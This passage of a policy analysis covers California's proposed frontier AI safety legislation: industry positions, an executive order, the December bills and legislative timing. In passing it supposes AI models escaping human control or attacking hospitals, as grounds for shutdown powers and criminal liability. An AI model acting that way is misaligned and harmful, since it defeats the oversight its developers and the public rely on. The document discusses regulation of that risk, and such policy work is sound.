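| Microsoft | The ability to shut down computing clusters, identity checks on cloud customers, and an externally controlled "safety brake" for high-consequence systems | A brake is a technical control, and the law would still have to say which officials can order its use |
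| Google | Europe's code of practice, and external audits under the White House accord | Under the accord, it chooses its own auditor |
| Meta | External audits under the White House accord | It chooses its own auditor, and it refused to sign the European code |

Anthropic is closest to California's position. It endorsed SB 53 in 2025, saying that it would prefer federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. Its chief executive's proposal to let the government block dangerous models goes beyond GovOps's emergency order in one respect, because the government could stop a model over a bad test result before any emergency arose. Anthropic also asked for protection against political favoritism and would probably press for that in a California bill.

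OpenAI's main disagreement is likely to be about who makes the rules. In August 2025 it urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had joined the European code or agreed to federal testing. SB 53 already allows this in a limited way, by letting Cal OES accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal system. If the same approach applied to the whole package, California's standards would have little effect on any company that had signed up elsewhere. That would be reasonable if the other system were equally demanding, but California could not tell whether the federal tests were, because they are voluntary and mostly secret.

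In its December paper, Microsoft accepts more of the mechanisms for a shutdown than critics of SB 1047 did in 2024. Microsoft also rents out computing power, so its commercial position differs from that of a company that only builds models. Identity checks on cloud customers would cost Microsoft money, but a small competitor would find them harder to afford.

The most recent evidence on Google and Meta is the White House accord, in which both agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. It is now hard for either company to argue that outside audits are impossible. They can still object to an auditor who is assigned by California, has a right to enter their buildings and must report to the state. The accord has none of these features, which would make an audit hard for the companies to control.

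Political spending also indicates what the industry wants. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a campaign group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favor light national rules over separate state laws. Meta set up its own group for California elections. In early 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. A lawmaker who votes for the package can therefore expect help from one part of the industry and well-funded opposition from another.

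### Business groups, conservatives and other critics

Trade associations have opposed milder measures than these. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which represents technology companies, opposed SB 53 in 2025. Associations also opposed the standards commission in an earlier version of SB 813, so they will probably object to GovOps's state standards.

Conservative critics focus on the number of state laws. *Newsom Backtracks on AI Rules*, an American Spectator column published before the November report, argued that companies cannot redesign their models every time a legislature passes new rules. It cited more than 1,500 AI bills introduced in a single year. That figure overstates the burden, since most bills never become law and many deal with subjects such as political deepfakes or chatbots for children. The argument is stronger against California's shutdown power, which would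 affect customers in every state.

Trump wants a single set of national AI rules, but not all Republicans oppose the individual ideas in California's recommendations. A Texas Republican co-wrote the federal kill switch bill, and Trump's Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline in June. Newsom and Trump disagree partly over whether the state or federal government should hold the power.

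Republicans alone could not block a bill in Sacramento, because Democrats held more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses in the last session. The greater danger to the package comes from Democrats who are close to the technology industry. In 2024 Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed SB 1047, and a Democratic governor vetoed it.

Labour unions and civil-liberties groups have less at stake in most of the package, because GovOps focused on catastrophic risk and did not address layoffs, workplace surveillance or biased hiring. Unions might still care about protection for contractors who report dangers. The shutdown power is the obvious concern for civil-liberties groups because of its effect on speech. Lawmakers could win some of these groups over by requiring a named decision-maker, written findings and quick review by a judge.

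### What an executive order can do

Newsom announced on 1 December that he would sign an executive order the following week. It would let state agencies "fast-track their administrative work" and be ready when the new laws passed, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). As of 8 December, there was no public report that he had signed it.

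An order of this kind can prepare for a law but cannot replace one:

| Subject | What the governor could order now | What needs a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Draft them and publish them as voluntary guidance | Make developers comply |
| Auditors | Speed up the criteria for IVOs and recruit staff to assess applicants | Make developers admit auditors and show them their records |
| Incident reports | Design a short form and invite earlier reports | Impose the 48-hour deadline and widen the definition |
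| Whistleblowers | Set up a team to handle their reports | Protect contractors and former employees from retaliation |
| Emergency shutdown | Agree on emergency contacts and hold voluntary drills | Order a company to stop a model |
| Automated research | Design a standard way to measure it | Require the figures and impose a cap |

Staff could save a lot of time by drafting some of the regulations before a law passes, though they would have to redo part of the work if lawmakers changed the bills. The agency cannot adopt binding rules until a statute gives it the authority.

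A governor's executive orders normally stay in force until a later governor withdraws them, so Becerra could keep Newsom's order, change it or cancel it on his first day in office. When reporters asked Newsom whether he was trying to influence his successor, he replied that he was doing his job and that there was "no time to waste".

AVERI has urged Newsom to use his "existing authorities" if he does not call a special session. One of these is the state's buying power. In his September order, Newsom cited a March 2026 order directing agencies to protect civil rights and privacy when they buy AI. A new order could tell them to favor developers that accept independent audits. Courts give a state more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, so this preference would be easier to defend against a Commerce Clause challenge than a regulation would be. But it would put little pressure on developers,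 because a $50 million state contract is only 0.5% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and the company could decline to bid.

The governor also has wide powers after proclaiming a state of emergency. The California Emergency Services Act lists cyberterrorism among the possible causes, along with fire, flood and epidemic. A governor might try to use these powers against a model that was attacking hospitals. However, the act does not mention shutting down AI models, and a company would argue that the governor was stretching a law meant for disasters. Critics made a similar argument about the Commerce Department's use of export controls in June. The act is a poor substitute for a statute that defines what triggers a shutdown and guarantees a hearing.

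### The bills introduced on 7 December

Lawmakers introduced more than a dozen AI bills on the first day of the new session, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Common Dreams' *California Moves to Rein In Runaway AI Development 'While There's Still Time'* (2026) quoted one lawmaker who wanted to make sure "humans remain in control of AI". Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills from the report but did not name them. Senator Jerry McNerney has committed to a bill on safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

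Some of the December bills go further than GovOps did:

| Subject | GovOps's recommendation | In the December bills |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on research computing | Every quarter, to the state | Every month, to the public, under Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 |
| Automated AI research | A cap held in reserve | Limits for the largest laboratories under SB 27, and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI in another bill |
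| On-site auditors | Independent organisations licensed by the state | State evaluators |
| Punishment | Orders to fix a breach or stop a model | Criminal liability for developers whose models escape human control |

On 20 October, four weeks before GovOps published its report, Becker announced a bill to slow AI development, so SB 27 did not result solely from the recommendations. The CBS News report *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls the bill's limits "speed limits". According to Focal News, the bill is aimed at the five fastest-moving laboratories. This keeps the burden off smaller companies, but the state would need a ranking method that laboratories could not manipulate. A sixth laboratory close behind could also take over the work that the top five had to slow down.

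SB 27 would also let Cal OES limit the deployment of frontier models, White reports. Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors the bill and supports others that would add to SB 53's reporting duties, make developers liable for harm, and ban the sale of sensitive personal data for AI training. The liability bill would bring back the part of SB 1047 that Newsom left out of his September order. Bonta's support matters because his office enforces SB 53 and knows where it falls short. His office would also benefit from stronger laws, which would make cases like the one against OpenAI easier to win.

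Criminal liability could undermine GovOps's proposals on incident reports. If every loss of control could lead to prosecution, a developer's lawyers would advise its engineers to write down as little as possible, and the state would learn less. Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting criminal penalties to people who knowingly hide an incident or ignore a shutdown order, which would make honest reporting the safer choice.

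### Becerra's pledge

Becerra, a former California attorney general and US health secretary, takes office on 4 January 2027. In a statement that the governor's office reprinted, he said California had the country's first frontier AI safety law but not yet its strongest, and "that begins to change in January". He promised to work with the Legislature on four things:

- robust standards
- independent verification
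- full incident reporting
- real shutdown authority

Becerra did not mention the cap on automated research, the most contested of GovOps's main proposals, but he said he would "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to", which leaves room for a cap later. He may not oppose one, but the omission suggests that supporters of SB 27 have more persuading to do than supporters of audits. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the bill's launch, has already publicly urged Becerra to make it a priority.

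Becerra's pledge is also general enough to fit a weak bill. Independent verification could mean auditors assigned by the state or chosen by the companies. Shutdown authority could let officials act immediately or require them to go to a judge first. He has no record of signing or vetoing bills as governor, so his position on these details will become clear only when lawmakers start to negotiate them.

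### How soon a law could take effect

The session's main work begins on 4 January. The state constitution normally bars committees from acting on a new bill until the 31st day after its introduction, so the earliest hearings on the December bills would be on 7 January. In a typical year, each house has until early June to pass its own bills and send them to the other. The Legislature finishes in mid-September, and the governor has until mid-October to sign or veto the bills it passed.

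A bill that follows this timetable takes effect on 1 January 2028. Lawmakers have two faster options:

| Route | Votes needed | When the law takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Regular session | A simple majority in each house | 1 January 2028 |
| Special session | A simple majority in each house | On the 91st day after the special session ends |
| Urgency bill | Two-thirds of each house | As soon as the governor signs it |

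Newsom would prefer a special session. Laws passed in one would need a two-thirds vote to take effect immediately, though Lost Coast Outpost reported that the session itself would allow this. An earlier special session is a better guide to the timing. Newsom called it in December 2022 to address oil companies' profits, and he signed the resulting law on 28 March 2023. The law took effect on 26 June, more than six months after the session began but half a year sooner than an ordinary bill would have.

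Only the governor can call a special session, and lawmakers may then legislate only on the subjects the governor specifies. Newsom could still call one before he leaves office, but Becerra would almost certainly be governor by the time a bill was ready. Becerra's spokesperson did not immediately respond when CalMatters asked about the idea.

A two-thirds vote would require 54 of the 80 Assembly members and 27 of the 40 senators. SB 1047 received fewer than 50 votes in the Assembly in 2024. The attacks of 2026 may have changed some minds, but supporters could not count on enough votes to pass the whole package as an urgency law. An urgency law also cannot create a public office or change the duties of an existing one. It therefore could not create an AI safety commissioner, and a bill that gave shutdown powers to a named official could be challenged.

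AVERI's argument for speed is convincing for some of the recommendations. Developers could start meeting a 48-hour deadline for incident reports almost as soon as a law required it, and extending whistleblower protection needs no new institution. Mandatory audits cannot start that quickly, because California has no approved IVOs yet. A cap on automated research would first need an agreed way to measure it.

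Lawmakers could therefore put the reporting and whistleblower rules in an early bill, with an urgency clause if they had the votes. That bill could also include the shutdown power if the Legislature had settled who would use it, what evidence they would need and how soon a judge would review the order. The standards, the audits and any cap could follow in the regular session, when committees would have several months to work out the details.
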